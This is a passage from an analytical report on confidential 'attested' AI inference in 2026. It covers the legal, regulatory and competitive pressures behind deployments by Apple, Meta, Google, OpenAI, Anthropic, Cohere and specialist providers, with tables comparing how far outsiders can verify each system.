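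A court can still order a service that keeps no records to start keeping them. In 2007 film studios were suing the operators of TorrentSpy, a website that helped people find files to download. The site's servers held visitors' network addresses in temporary memory for a few hours at most and did not log them. A magistrate judge ordered the operators to begin preserving the addresses, an order that LLRX's *E-Discovery Update* (2007) called unprecedented. The district judge refused to overturn it in *Columbia Pictures, Inc. v. Bunnell* (Cooper, 2007), reasoning that data in memory counts as stored information if the operator can obtain it.

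A provider of attested inference could not copy prompts from memory, which makes its position stronger than TorrentSpy's. But a judge might order it to write new software that recorded them. A transparency log would expose the new version, but if there were no log, users might not notice the change. No court seems to have decided how far such an order could go, and a provider would argue that rebuilding its service was out of proportion to the case.

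A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to keep relevant evidence, so one that switched to a system without logs after being sued could face the kind of accusation that OpenAI now faces. The 2025 agreement ended OpenAI's special duty under Wang's order but expressly left the ordinary federal rule on lost electronic evidence in place. Logs can also help the company that keeps them. The penalties the publishers want include a ban on OpenAI using the 20 million chats in its defence, and a provider with no logs would struggle to prove that its model rarely copies articles.

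Altman has suggested that the law should protect conversations with an AI system much as it protects those with a doctor or lawyer. Barczentewicz, in *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*, connects this idea to OpenAI's dispute with the Times. Such a privilege could cover saved chats on ordinary servers, but legislators or courts would have to create it, whereas a company can adopt encryption without waiting for them.

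### The terms set by the largest banks

In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts from its strongest models for at least 30 days, and regulated companies reacted quickly. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5 while its lawyers reviewed the new terms, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's 30-Day Data Policy Exposes Enterprise AI Governance Gaps*. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that data retained for safety monitoring might also become visible to governments.

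The largest banks had enough influence to negotiate terms. Anthropic consulted more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators class as systemically important to the global economy. It worked closely with the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Help Net Security reported that eight of the group's members spent months on the terms. Scott DePasquale, who runs the group, said they had defined who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can see, and when, if ever, a person may look.

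Their answers shaped Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which lets a bank store its records under its own keys and has the bank's staff, not Anthropic's, review alerts. This fits how regulators already supervise banks, because a bank can show an examiner where its records are, who has opened them and which trained employees handled an alert. The arrangement shifts legal exposure to the bank but doesn't remove it, because someone suing the bank can still demand the records.

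None of the terms DePasquale listed requires proof of which software reads a prompt while the model processes it. Eligible customers accepted ZDR, a promise not to store data, while Anthropic prepared EFS. Banks are probably used to relying on such promises, since they already depend on contracts and audits for much of their computing. They are also more likely than an individual user to get compensation if a supplier breaks a promise.

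Banks were concerned about competition as well as regulation. PYMNTS's *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reports that banks and other companies fear that sharing proprietary knowledge with AI developers could help train future competitors. Anthropic says it never trains on business customers' data without permission, but a bank with this fear would want to control its records even if no examiner required it. Public accounts of the negotiations do not separate the two motives.

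### Duties to keep, report and hand over

Some laws require companies to keep records that a stateless AI service would discard. American securities firms must keep business communications for at least three years. Under the EU's AI Act, providers and users of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months once those provisions apply. These duties are compatible with attested inference if the customer keeps the record. The inference provider's software would need to send the customer a complete log before erasing its own copy, and the customer would then have to protect that log.

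Laws against child sexual abuse material are harder to reconcile with a sealed system. American providers must report apparent material once they know about it, but the law does not require them to search for it. A provider that could not see its users' images might rarely learn of such material, and so might rarely have to report any. OpenAI has chosen to scan images anyway, even for ZDR customers. Giving up that scanning for privacy might be lawful, but few large companies would want to defend that publicly.

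A lawsuit over a mass shooting in Canada concerns what a provider should do with what it learns from users' conversations. In June 2025 OpenAI closed an account attributed to Jesse Van Rootselaar for violating its rules on violent content. It did not tell the police, because it judged that the conversations did not show an imminent and credible risk. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and in February 2026 killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The province, a school district and private plaintiffs are now suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In a letter published in April, Altman expressed regret that OpenAI had not alerted the authorities.

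On 3 December a federal judge in California ruled that most of the conversations must become public (Infobae, *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT*, 2026). The judge rejected OpenAI's arguments for secrecy, which were based on the Canadian police investigation, a US law on stored communications and privacy in British Columbia. Only instructions for making weapons and one person's name will stay hidden.

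The case gives a provider reasons both for and against sealing its system so that it cannot read conversations. If OpenAI had been unable to read them, it would have had nothing to publish, and could have argued that it never knew of a danger. But the plaintiffs could then have accused it of negligently designing a service that could not detect one. The order also identifies ChatGPT's own replies to a user who claimed to be a minor with mental health problems as a central issue, and sealing the system would not change those replies. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing gives the company only an alert's category and severity, so it might know enough for a court to ask why it did nothing, but too little to give the police anything useful.

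Governments can also press companies to weaken the design. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for iCloud backups from British users, after the government reportedly ordered it to provide access. A similar order could require a company to change its inference software. Apple's transparency log would make a secret change difficult, but it would not stop Apple from withdrawing PCC from a country or publishing a weaker version there.

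### Whether law caused any particular deployment

Germany's patient record is the only clear case here in which a rule led to the use of a TEE, and it is not an AI service. The ChatGPT preservation order cannot have prompted Apple's PCC, announced in 2024, or Meta's Private Processing, announced in April 2025, because both came before it. Meta's main constraint was its promise that it could not read WhatsApp messages. The law gave that promise some force, because regulators can punish companies for deceiving users about privacy, but no statute had required Meta to make it.

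OpenAI is the strongest example of litigation as a cause. In November 2025, while resisting the demand for 20 million chats, it announced that it was speeding up its privacy work. *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a long-term plan to encrypt ChatGPT messages on the user's device so that even OpenAI could not read them. Automated systems would look for safety problems and pass only serious cases to a small team of reviewers. The announcement directly links the lawsuit to the kind of privacy that attested inference is meant to provide.

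But OpenAI was also trying to win public support against the Times, and promising stronger encryption helped. It described the encryption as part of a long-term roadmap, which may have existed before the dispute. The 20 million chats came only from consumer accounts, yet the first users of Private Inference, a year later, were business customers. OpenAI may have started with them because a business can handle its own safety alerts. The lawsuit probably made the project more urgent, but the public evidence does not show that the project depended on it.

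Among the specialists, Mortensen cited the preservation order when introducing OpenPCC, and argued that the only way a provider can guarantee that nobody will subpoena prompts is not to store them. The order gave Mortensen's company a vivid example for its customers, but OpenPCC's design followed Apple's, which was already more than a year old.

Regulated customers asked for and received control over storage, keys and human review, and Anthropic changed a policy it had defended as necessary for safety. If European bank supervisors began to interpret DORA's wording on data in use strictly, these customers would have a reason to ask for attestation too.

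## Competitive pressure and the order of events

Law accounts for few of the deployments so far, which leaves competition as an obvious candidate. Apple announced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in June 2024, and other large companies followed over the next two and a half years. The order alone does not show that they were responding to Apple, since companies with unrelated reasons would also have come after the first one.

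### How long the others took

| Date | Event | Months after Apple's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Apple announces PCC | 0 |
| September 2024 | Microsoft makes cloud machines with confidential H100 GPUs generally available | 3 |
| April 2025 | Meta announces Private Processing | 10 |
| November 2025 | Google announces Private AI Compute | 17 |
| September 2026 | Cohere adds an Encrypted tier to Model Vault | 27 |
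| November 2026 | OpenAI announces its alpha test of Private Inference | 29 |

Announcement dates are a poor guide to when a company decided to build. NCC Group began assessing Google's system in April 2025, the month Meta announced its own, so Google's project can't have been a reaction to Meta's announcement. Meta's auditors were also working in the first half of 2025, which means both companies had something for auditors to inspect within about a year of Apple's June 2024 announcement. Product schedules may explain much of the seven-month gap between Meta's and Google's announcements. Neither company seems to have published a start date, so either project could have begun before Apple's announcement.

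### Four explanations and what each predicts

If the others were imitating Apple, their designs should share Apple's distinctive features, and Apple's closest competitors should have moved fastest. The designs fit the first prediction fairly well. Trail of Bits thought nobody had applied non-targetability to machine learning before Apple, and Meta then promised it for WhatsApp. Mortensen openly modelled OpenPCC on Apple's system. eWeek's *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI* (2025) presented Google's launch as a competing version of PCC, but the similarities it listed, such as TEEs and encrypted memory, are common to almost all attested inference.

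The order of the announcements fits competitive pressure less well. Google competes with Apple in phones and assistants far more directly than Meta does, yet Meta announced first. A company could also decide to build a system for its own reasons and then borrow from the best published design. Imitation therefore explains the design of these systems better than the decision to build them.

A different explanation is that usable confidential GPUs reached everyone at about the same time. If so, companies that depend on NVIDIA should have launched soon after they could get the hardware, whatever Apple did, and companies with their own chips should have kept their own timetables. Apple and Google started on their own chips, and Meta announced its system seven months after Microsoft's confidential H100 machines became generally available. OpenAI fits less well, because Microsoft was previewing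 a confidential version of OpenAI's Whisper in September 2024, and OpenAI took another 26 months to announce a test of its own service.

Whisper is much smaller than OpenAI's main models, though, which may explain the delay. Large models need several GPUs, and NVIDIA did not encrypt the links between them until its Blackwell generation. The cloud company CoreWeave announced plans in October to offer confidential computing on NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin. OpenAI still says it needs more confidential capacity. Hardware supply therefore probably affected when companies could offer large models this way. But Anthropic also runs models at large scale and has announced no such service, so access to hardware does not by itself lead a company to build one.

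If a company built attested inference to meet one product's need, it would probably use the technology only in that product. WhatsApp's message summaries fit this pattern closely, but Incognito Chat does not, because Meta had no technical need to build it. Apple and Google both wanted to move sensitive phone features to larger models, so they could have built similar systems without either copying the other. Cohere and OpenAI had no comparable need, because their business customers already accepted contracts.

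Customer demand should leave the clearest evidence. Customers would ask for attestation before a company built it, then pay for it or switch providers to get it. The best example is Apple's insistence that Google meet PCC's rules, but few buyers have as much influence over a supplier.

Companies' own statements help only a little in choosing between these explanations. Faisal quotes Altman as saying that the reason for Private Inference was that stronger privacy would make frontier AI "useful for a lot more work". That describes a wish to win new business rather than to match a competitor. OpenAI's job advertisement for private computing engineers covers ChatGPT and future consumer devices, so its plans extend well beyond the business customers who complained about data retention in 2026. But companies seldom say they are copying a rival, so their silence about Apple proves little.

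### Anthropic, OpenAI and the fight over stored prompts

The 2026 dispute over stored prompts is a closer test because Anthropic and OpenAI sell similar products to many of the same buyers, and each knew what the other was offering.

Anthropic imposed its 30-day retention rule in June. It later warned that the rule could hurt its business if competitors did not follow, in a risk report that Axios dates to the week before OpenAI's response. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero data retention (ZDR) and previewed Private Safety Processing. Without naming Anthropic, it wrote that customers had to let the provider keep sensitive content to use some recent models, which conflicted with many organisations' obligations. It also said its customers had asked for predictability.

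According to The Next Web, the Wall Street Journal interpreted the preview as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. Microsoft's presence among the early testers supports that reading, because the company had restricted its employees' use of Claude Fable 5.

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) in September, but work on it began before OpenAI's preview on 19 August. CNA's *Anthropic plans to change enterprise data retention policy, source says* reported on 20 August that the new system had been in development for months and that more than 100 customers were involved. The source was anonymous, and Anthropic had an interest in not appearing to follow OpenAI, but Anthropic could not have consulted 100 companies in a day. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* says that Anthropic feared rivals would offer ZDR,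 that OpenAI did so, and that Anthropic gave way less than a month later. However, OpenAI had offered ZDR before August and was promising to keep it.

Competition could still have driven it. A bank that disliked Anthropic's rule could have gone to OpenAI from the first day, and Anthropic's warning shows the company was thinking about this. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* relays a CNBC interview in which Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of the Americas, described hundreds of hours of work with customers on an alternative. Customers' complaints matter more when a rival offers better terms, so customer pressure and competition are hard to separate here.

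By the time Anthropic opened its beta on 23 November, the two labs' systems had grown more alike. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the cloud company runs Anthropic's software, which makes occasional 15-minute scans of the records the customer has stored. Jon Turow, who leads Anthropic's safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic would also receive an alert, though it could not open the related data. Anthropic's September announcement had described alerts going only to the customer. Anthropic gave up custody of the records but still required that they be held for 30 days, while OpenAI still promised zero data retention.

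This is good evidence that the labs compete over privacy terms, because one lab tried to impose a stricter rule, a rival advertised a looser one, and the first lab changed its terms within months. It is much weaker evidence about attestation, since neither lab had announced any for the competing systems. The most influential customers bargained over storage, keys and human review. If concessions on these were enough to keep their business, competition gave Anthropic little reason to offer attestation as well.

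Rivalry with Anthropic is unlikely to have started OpenAI's work on private inference and safety processing, although OpenAI announced the Private Inference test two days after Anthropic's beta. Metz was already describing the test as under way on 23 November. OpenAI had introduced the service at its developer conference on 29 September, and *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* reports that it then expected to launch a preview in the autumn. Tetali was publicly discussing confidential computing and attestation for OpenAI's safety checks before the August preview, and OpenAI's plan to encrypt ChatGPT messages goes back to November 2025, seven months before Anthropic's retention rule. Rivalry may have affected the date of Altman's post, or OpenAI's decision to sell Private Inference and Private Safety Processing together.

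### What worried customers did

In mid-September The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model Use* reported that large companies feared Anthropic or OpenAI might learn from their intellectual property, and were demanding new guarantees or cutting back their use of the labs' models. Both labs said they did not train on business customers' data by default.

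According to NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears*, the software company Palantir pressed Anthropic for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention. Booz Allen Hamilton, a consultancy, barred its staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* reports that a large US utility cancelled a planned trial of Fable because Anthropic would not give a similar guarantee. The drug company Novo Nordisk kept using Claude but banned proprietary data from it, and the defence company Northrop Grumman ran open-source models on servers disconnected from outside networks.

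None of these reports describes a company moving to attested inference. Even Nvidia, which makes the GPUs that most of these services use, kept Anthropic's models for less sensitive tasks and ran its own Nemotron models for the rest. Palantir and the utility wanted a firmer promise, whereas attestation helps customers check whether a provider is keeping its existing one.

Security specialists quoted in Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* also discussed responses other than attested cloud inference. John Strand, owner of Black Hills Information Security, compared the outcry to early fears about cloud computing, which faded as companies got used to it. For data too sensitive for a lab to log, he recommended running open-weight models locally, as Black Hills does. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs thought the labs would gain little from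 true zero retention and expected customers to get used to the 30-day rule. Anthropic's concessions to large customers count against Swift's prediction, but Strand's advice matches what Nvidia and Northrop Grumman were doing.

Microsoft, meanwhile, was offering worried customers isolated cloud environments that send no data to outside AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, though customers have to trust Microsoft. These environments compete with attested inference for the same buyers. Tom's Hardware notes that they are costly and that at least one customer was still considering them.

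Some of the complaints would have been harder to settle with a contract. According to Kerner, OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private research had helped its model solve part of the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A provider that runs published, attested software and keeps no copies could show that the research never reached its training data. The telecoms company C Spire worried instead about technical usage data, including which applications the models connect to, and attested inference could hide only some of that.

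### How sellers used the disputes

Cohere launched its Encrypted tier on 16 September, two days after press reports of the restrictions. Kerner's account of the launch opened with the disputes at OpenAI and Anthropic and described Cohere as offering to do better. The comparison was probably Kerner's own, since Cohere's quoted statements mention neither lab. On the same day, Cohere signed an agreement to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha, and Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, described the combined company's AI as powerful enough to compete but "secure and governable enough to trust".

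The disputes gave Cohere a good moment to launch, but they did not cause it to build the product. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* was online by 7 August, more than a month before the press reported the restrictions. Cohere may have been responding to the June retention rule, but seven weeks would be very little time to design, build and document such a system. More likely, it built the product to stand out by offering control over data, since its models are not the strongest available.

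CoreWeave used the same fear more openly. When it announced its security plans in October, it warned that a cloud provider might run its own AI models and learn from customers' interactions. It said that it, by contrast, does not compete with its customers' model suppliers. It also promised customers control of their encryption keys and of staff access to their servers. Attested inference depends on protecting data during processing, which CoreWeave still only intended to offer, so it was using the fear to sell its service before it had that protection.

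### Evidence that buyers want attestation

The clearest sign of interest from regulated buyers comes from software sold to them. In August, GitLab (2026) let customers who run its development tools on their own servers power its coding assistant with Privatemode, a service that runs models inside confidential hardware. GitLab described customers whose compliance teams had forbidden them to send source code to an outside AI service, and who therefore either bought scarce GPUs or did without AI. Selling attested inference to these customers could open a new market instead of taking sales from another provider. GitLab evidently expects demand, but adding a supplier takes little effort, and the option's availability does not show how many customers have chosen it.

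Surveys by sellers need more caution. Fortanix (2026), which sells confidential computing software, reported that 93% of AI leaders understood that ordinary encryption does not protect data while AI processes it. Half said they could fully verify that protection was in place. Awareness of the problem may never lead to a purchase. The share who said they could verify protection is surprisingly high if "fully verify" means checking an attestation, because few services allowed that in 2026. Many respondents were probably thinking of something looser, such as a supplier's certificate.

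Actual usage suggests the opposite. TEE providers get a tiny share of OpenRouter's traffic, and because switching providers there is easy, that share is better evidence of preference than a questionnaire. It is still imperfect, because the buyers most worried about privacy might avoid such a marketplace.

Consumers have had almost no chance to show what they would pay. Apple, Google and Meta include attested inference in phones and apps that people already use, and do not charge separately for it. People may value the protection, or they may use a feature because it summarises their messages well and never learn how it works. Incognito Chat is a better test of whether they value the protection, because its users can choose between a private and an ordinary version of the same assistant. Meta does not appear to have published figures comparing the two.

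### The forecast for mid-2027

In December 2025, one forecast put the chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both launch private AI clouds by mid-2027 at about 70%. It drew on OpenAI's promise of stronger encryption, made during its dispute with The New York Times, and on Anthropic's published design for protecting prompts and weights. According to the forecast, the technology would eventually become the default way people use AI online.

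With about seven months left, the part about OpenAI looks sound. A test with a few customers would hardly count as a launch when Apple, Google and Meta already had systems in production. But OpenAI has a named product, a form for interested companies and a stated aim of expanding, so it seems likely to release the product more widely to businesses by mid-2027 if it can get the hardware.

Anthropic looks much less likely to meet the deadline. It has announced no attested service for customers, and it has just spent months building a different way to address their complaints.

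The forecast requires both OpenAI and Anthropic to launch, so its probability cannot exceed that of the less likely launch. Suppose, as rough judgements, that OpenAI has an 80% chance of launching and Anthropic 20%. The chance of both would be 16% if the launches were independent, and at most 20%, if Anthropic launched only in cases where OpenAI did too. An estimate of 70% now looks far too high, though it was reasonable to expect OpenAI to launch.

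Two things could make the lower estimate wrong. Anthropic could already have a service in private testing, and the beta opened less than three months after EFS was announced. OpenAI's service could also start to win regulated customers who had been content with EFS. If Anthropic then announced attested inference and said its customers were asking for it, that would be much stronger evidence of competitive pressure than any event in the sequence since 2024.

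## How far rivals match Apple's design

If OpenAI or Anthropic did launch a full service, customers would still need to know how much of it outsiders could check. Apple's five requirements set a demanding public standard, but they are aims that any company can claim to share, so outsiders need concrete evidence. Whether a provider keeps a promise to store nothing, or to give staff no way in, depends on the programs running on its servers. Researchers therefore need copies of those programs, and users need a client that refuses to connect to servers running any others. Non-targetability needs a relay that the provider does not control and a record of which machines are genuine. Verifiable transparency also depends on who keeps the list of approved fingerprints, and on whether outsiders have the access and incentive to look for faults.

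### Eight questions for eight systems

The table is current as of early December 2026. "C" marks an answer that an outside auditor, researcher or volunteer has checked and written about. "S" marks an answer based on the company's own statements. "Not disclosed" means no public statement settles the question.

| Question | Apple, own chips | Apple on Google Cloud | Meta | Google | OpenAI's test | Cohere | NEAR AI | Phala |
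|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company publish all production programs? | Yes, within 90 days (C) | Promised (S) | To eligible researchers (S) | No, only fingerprints (C) | Not disclosed | Promised (S) | Yes (C) | Source code, built at startup (C) |
| Does the client refuse unlisted software? | Yes (S) | Yes (S) | Yes (C) | Relies on Google's check (C) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | With a strict client (C) | With a strict client (S) |
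| Who holds the reference values? | Apple, in a public log (C) | Apple (S) | Meta, in Cloudflare's log (C) | Google, internally (C) | Not disclosed | Cohere, registered with Intel (S) | NEAR AI, on a public blockchain (C) | Phala, unless the customer fixes a release (S) |
| Does an independent relay hide the sender? | Yes (S) | Same requirement, no details (S) | Yes, but some features later connect directly (S) | Yes (C) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
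| Can researchers run the software or reach a test node? | Yes, on a Mac (C) | Promised (S) | Eligible researchers (S) | Inspection planned (S) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Public software images (C) | Public code and live attestation (C) |
| Does the company keep a list of genuine hardware? | Certificates, with audited controls (C) | Yes, a ledger (S) | Yes, in the log (S) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
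| Has anyone published an outside audit? | Of how Apple sets up servers (C) | Not disclosed | Two reviews (C) | A summary (C) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Of a shared framework (C) | Of a shared framework (C) |
| Does a bounty cover the system? | Yes, up to $1 million (C) | Promised (S) | Yes (S) | Promised (S) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None known (C) | None known (C) |

Apple's original system has the most complete set of answers, and most have had some outside scrutiny. Outsiders have checked none of the answers for its extension to Google's servers, although the extension runs Apple's most capable model. The gap between Apple's two systems is wider than the one between its original system and Meta's.

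The blanks under OpenAI concern Private Inference itself. Miller links to a white paper, hosted on OpenAI's servers, whose file name matches the name of the companion system, Private Safety Processing. The paper OpenAI promised for September therefore seems to be public, and it may explain how the safety checks work. Cohere and OpenAI may also disclose more to business customers under contract than to the public.

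### Where the answers differ most

Google publishes a fingerprint for each application program, so outsiders can confirm that the list has not changed but cannot tell what the programs do. Apple and Meta let researchers examine the programs themselves, though Meta chooses who is eligible. Trail of Bits still rated the lack of reproducible builds in Meta's system as a high-severity finding because changing one instruction in one program could create a backdoor, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*.

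Apple has the same weakness to a lesser degree. *OpenPcc*, which compares several designs, notes that Apple publishes enough for others to examine what runs but not enough to rebuild it. Like Apple, Meta can let new programs handle prompts before researchers see them. It usually releases programs as it updates the service, but holds back those containing security fixes that a supplier has not yet made public, typically for up to 90 days and sometimes longer.

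Meta divides its log of reference values into 12 categories. They cover programs, but also the thresholds for its content checks and the list of trending topics that its models can draw on. Anyone can ask Cloudflare for the latest entries, and WhatsApp includes Cloudflare's public key so that it can recognise genuine ones. To run altered software, a Meta employee would have to either get it into the log, where it would leave a trace, or change the app.

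Unlike Apple's phones, Google's rely on the company's internal check, so an employee with enough control over that process could get a compromised server accepted without having to trick the phone. This difference is easy to miss because Apple and Google both describe their clients as verifying the server.

The protection that specialist providers offer depends heavily on the customer's software. NEAR AI records each change to its approved configurations on a public blockchain. But in May 2026 its gateway had no list of approved configurations to enforce, so any Intel machine with current security updates could pass the gateway's check, according to *Is private inference real yet?*, Miller's public registry. A customer could close the gap by using a client that held its own list. On 5 May such a client also detected that a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 had gone to a smaller Qwen model, which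 an ordinary client would not have noticed.

Apple, Meta and Google all hide users' network addresses with relays run by Cloudflare, Fastly or both, and Cloudflare also keeps Meta's log. The relay companies are independent of the AI providers, but because the three largest systems share them, a breach or a secret legal order at either company could affect all three. An attacker would still need the provider's help to connect an address to a readable prompt.

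How a relay is set up matters as much as whether a service has one. The relay standard requires a defence against the special-key attack that Meta's auditors reported, and Apple provides one by publishing its keys in its transparency log. But Apple's design also includes a fraud-detection step that passes along eight bits of information when a device receives its anonymous credential, enough to sort users into 256 groups. Apple has not disclosed what the bits contain, though only the protected servers process them.

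A relay does not require a large company's resources. OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* describes a small provider's service, which developers can turn on, that combines a relay with attested hardware. Cohere's customers would gain little from a relay because Cohere already knows who they are and gives each of them separate machines.

Meta and Apple both keep lists of genuine machines, which guard against an attacker who uses a stolen signing key, as in TEE.fail. For servers built on its own chips, Apple also samples machines already in use and rescans their circuit boards, comparing the scans with reference images to find tampering.

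The specialists have not described such a list. It may be more important for them than for Apple, since a small company has less control over the buildings that house its servers.

**Research access and rewards.** Apple's tools and bounty have already led to one serious finding, the flaw that Sentry's researcher reported. According to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*, Apple will consider any security problem with a "significant impact", even if it fits none of the listed categories. Meta lets eligible researchers run its components in an environment close to the real one, and its bounty programme accepts reports about the system.

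Volunteers examine NEAR AI's and Phala's public code without being offered a reward. They missed important faults before the November incidents, but outsiders have little chance of finding a comparable fault in Google's system.

### Which services use it

Counting companies exaggerates how far attested inference has spread, because a company may use it for one feature and run its main chatbot on ordinary servers. The next table therefore lists main chatbots separately from other features.

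| Company | Service with attested inference | Status | Main assistant or chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Larger Apple Intelligence requests | Live | Siri's complex requests use it |
| Meta | Message Summaries, Writing Help, Incognito Chat | Live; Side Chat in test | Ordinary Meta AI: none found |
| Google | Magic Cue, Recorder summaries | Live | Gemini: none found |
| OpenAI | Private Inference for businesses | In test | ChatGPT: encryption announced as a long-term plan |
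| Anthropic | None found | None found | Claude: none found |
| Cohere | Model Vault's Encrypted tier | Live | Sells mainly to businesses |
| Phala, Tinfoil, Chutes, Venice, OpenGradient | Access to models, or private chat | Live | The protected service is the main product |
| NEAR AI | Access to models for developers | Live | Chatbot went offline after the November attack |
| Microsoft | Rented confidential GPUs; a speech transcription preview | Live; in test | Copilot: not established |
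| Amazon | Attested machines for rent | Live | Amazon's assistant: not established |
| xAI, Mistral, Samsung | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Large Chinese phone and AI companies | Not established | Not established | Not established |

"None found" means that the company does not mention attested inference in its public descriptions of the service. "Not established" is a weaker finding and does not mean "no", since Samsung or a Chinese phone maker could have a working system that it describes only in its own security documents, in Korean or Chinese. Microsoft and Amazon already rent out most of the necessary hardware, so they could protect their assistants, but this isn't evidence that they do.

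Of the first five companies, three have live systems and a fourth is testing one. Only Apple uses attested inference by default for its main assistant's harder requests. Meta offers a protected mode that users have to choose. The ordinary versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI apparently run without attested inference, so most chatbot users still rely on a privacy policy.

The number of specialists is also inflated, because they resell one another's services. The May 2026 edition of Miller's registry includes tests of six models from RedPill, the gateway associated with Phala. Two ran on Phala's own machines, two came from NEAR AI and two from Chutes. Venice's models ran on NEAR AI's and Phala's systems. A customer who switched brands to escape a fault could end up on the same server.

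Traffic figures exist only for inference routed through OpenRouter, where TEE providers handle at most 0.5% of tokens. If that 0.5% includes the 40 billion or more tokens a day that Phala handled before 11 November, OpenRouter lost at least about a third of its attested inference when Phala's traffic stopped. Phala has advertised OpenRouter's enterprise tier as a live partner, so a provider's partner list is a poor measure of usage.

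Apple, Meta and Google do not appear to publish how many requests their systems handle. Google wrote in its 2025 brief that its infrastructure can serve its most advanced models at millions of queries a second, but that is a measure of capacity and doesn't show how often Pixel phones use it. Apple's and Meta's systems probably handle far more requests than the specialists' do, given how many people own an iPhone or use WhatsApp, but many of those people may never have turned the features on.

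### Outside attempts to grade providers

Miller's registry is the most systematic attempt to grade specialist providers. Every day, a program fetches each provider's attestation evidence and checks, among other things, that the report includes a fresh random number, that the hardware signed it, that it covers the encryption key, and that the GPU and the machine behind any gateway are also attested.

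Human reviewers then assign a stage by answering questions the program cannot settle. To reach Stage 1, a provider must make its software changes public, give users some protection against sudden upgrades, let outsiders confirm the measured code, and have no backdoors or debugging routes. A provider that fails an essential item stays at Stage 0. In the May edition, NEAR AI reached Stage 1, but only for customers using a strict client. Tinfoil reached it after an audit found that the settings its operator could change did not affect prompts. Chutes, as reached through RedPill, stayed at Stage 0 because it exposed too little evidence to judge. Venice's infrastructure fell between the two stages.

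Phala's own models also stayed at Stage 0. They ran on a development version of the operating system that let Phala's staff install a login key at startup. According to the registry, no check by the client could close this hole. Six months later, in November, an attacker obtained data from a Phala server running in a developer mode. The attacker may not have used the same route, but this kind of problem was already documented publicly in the registry.

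The framework was less useful for NEAR AI, whose customers were not protected from the attack in November despite its Stage 1 rating in May. The stages measure whether an operator could secretly change the software or read prompts, but not whether the published software has a flaw that an outsider could exploit.

The automatic results also need careful reading. Only one of the 22 models in the May edition passed every automatic layer required of it, and it belonged to Venice. KTibow later found that Venice's server could replace the key used to encrypt responses, a fault the program did not test for. The reviewers had put Tinfoil at Stage 1, but it passed no automatic layers on the same page because the program could not collect usable evidence from its servers. Several other failures came from timeouts or wrong model names.

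A pass can also mislead, because the registry relies on verification code from Phala that reads the signed statements from NVIDIA's and Intel's checking services without verifying their signatures. A forged statement could therefore pass. The registry openly lists this and other weaknesses, which makes it more trustworthy as a research tool but hard for an ordinary customer to use. It also doesn't cover relays, hardware lists or any of the large companies.

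*OpenPcc* compares the large companies' designs using seven properties: end-to-end encryption, deletion, reproducible builds, anonymity, remote attestation, separation of trust and hardware that anyone can buy. Its authors graded only what public documents showed. The main results for the three companies were:

| Property | Apple, own chips | Google | Anthropic's 2025 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end encryption | Full | Full | Partial |
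| Deletion after each request | Full | Full | Partial |
| Reproducible builds | Partial | None | None |
| Anonymity | Full | Full | None |
| Remote attestation | Full | Full | None |
| Separation of trust | None | Full | Full |
| Hardware anyone can buy | None | Partial | Partial |

Google has five full marks in the paper's table to Apple's four, even though researchers cannot examine any of Google's programs. Its lead depends on its full mark for "separation of trust", which means that the company running the service should not also be the one vouching for it. According to the paper's text, both Apple and Google fail this test. The table perhaps gives Google full marks because it uses AMD processors for part of the system. The text also credits Anthropic's design with remote attestation, but the table does not.

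The choice of properties also affects the result. One of them, hardware that anyone can buy, helps other companies copy a design and researchers reproduce it, but does little for the person whose prompt is on the server. The paper also gives its own prototype full marks on all seven properties. The prototype runs a small Llama model on one type of NVIDIA GPU, so it has not been tested against the problems of a service with millions of users. It is apparently unrelated to Mortensen's similarly named OpenPCC standard, whose working code was published the year before.

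Apple's move to Intel and NVIDIA hardware on Google Cloud would probably improve its marks for separation of trust and for hardware. InfoQ (2026) reports that DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, is providing independent attestation in addition to Google's own checks. If that covers Apple's servers, it would add another party that Google does not control. But the same grading rules would lower Apple's mark for builds until it publishes the software.

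*Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, written around December 2025, ranked Apple furthest ahead because of its physical security and its usable research environment. It described Google's system as very early and credited Meta for publishing two detailed audits, but noted that they had found gaps in the fundamentals. It concluded that users could not fully verify any of the three. The ranking is one writer's judgement, without a scoring method, but its order matches the first table. The four levels that Krstić proposed for Apple give a similar order, but carry less weight because they come from a competitor.

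### Whether Apple was first

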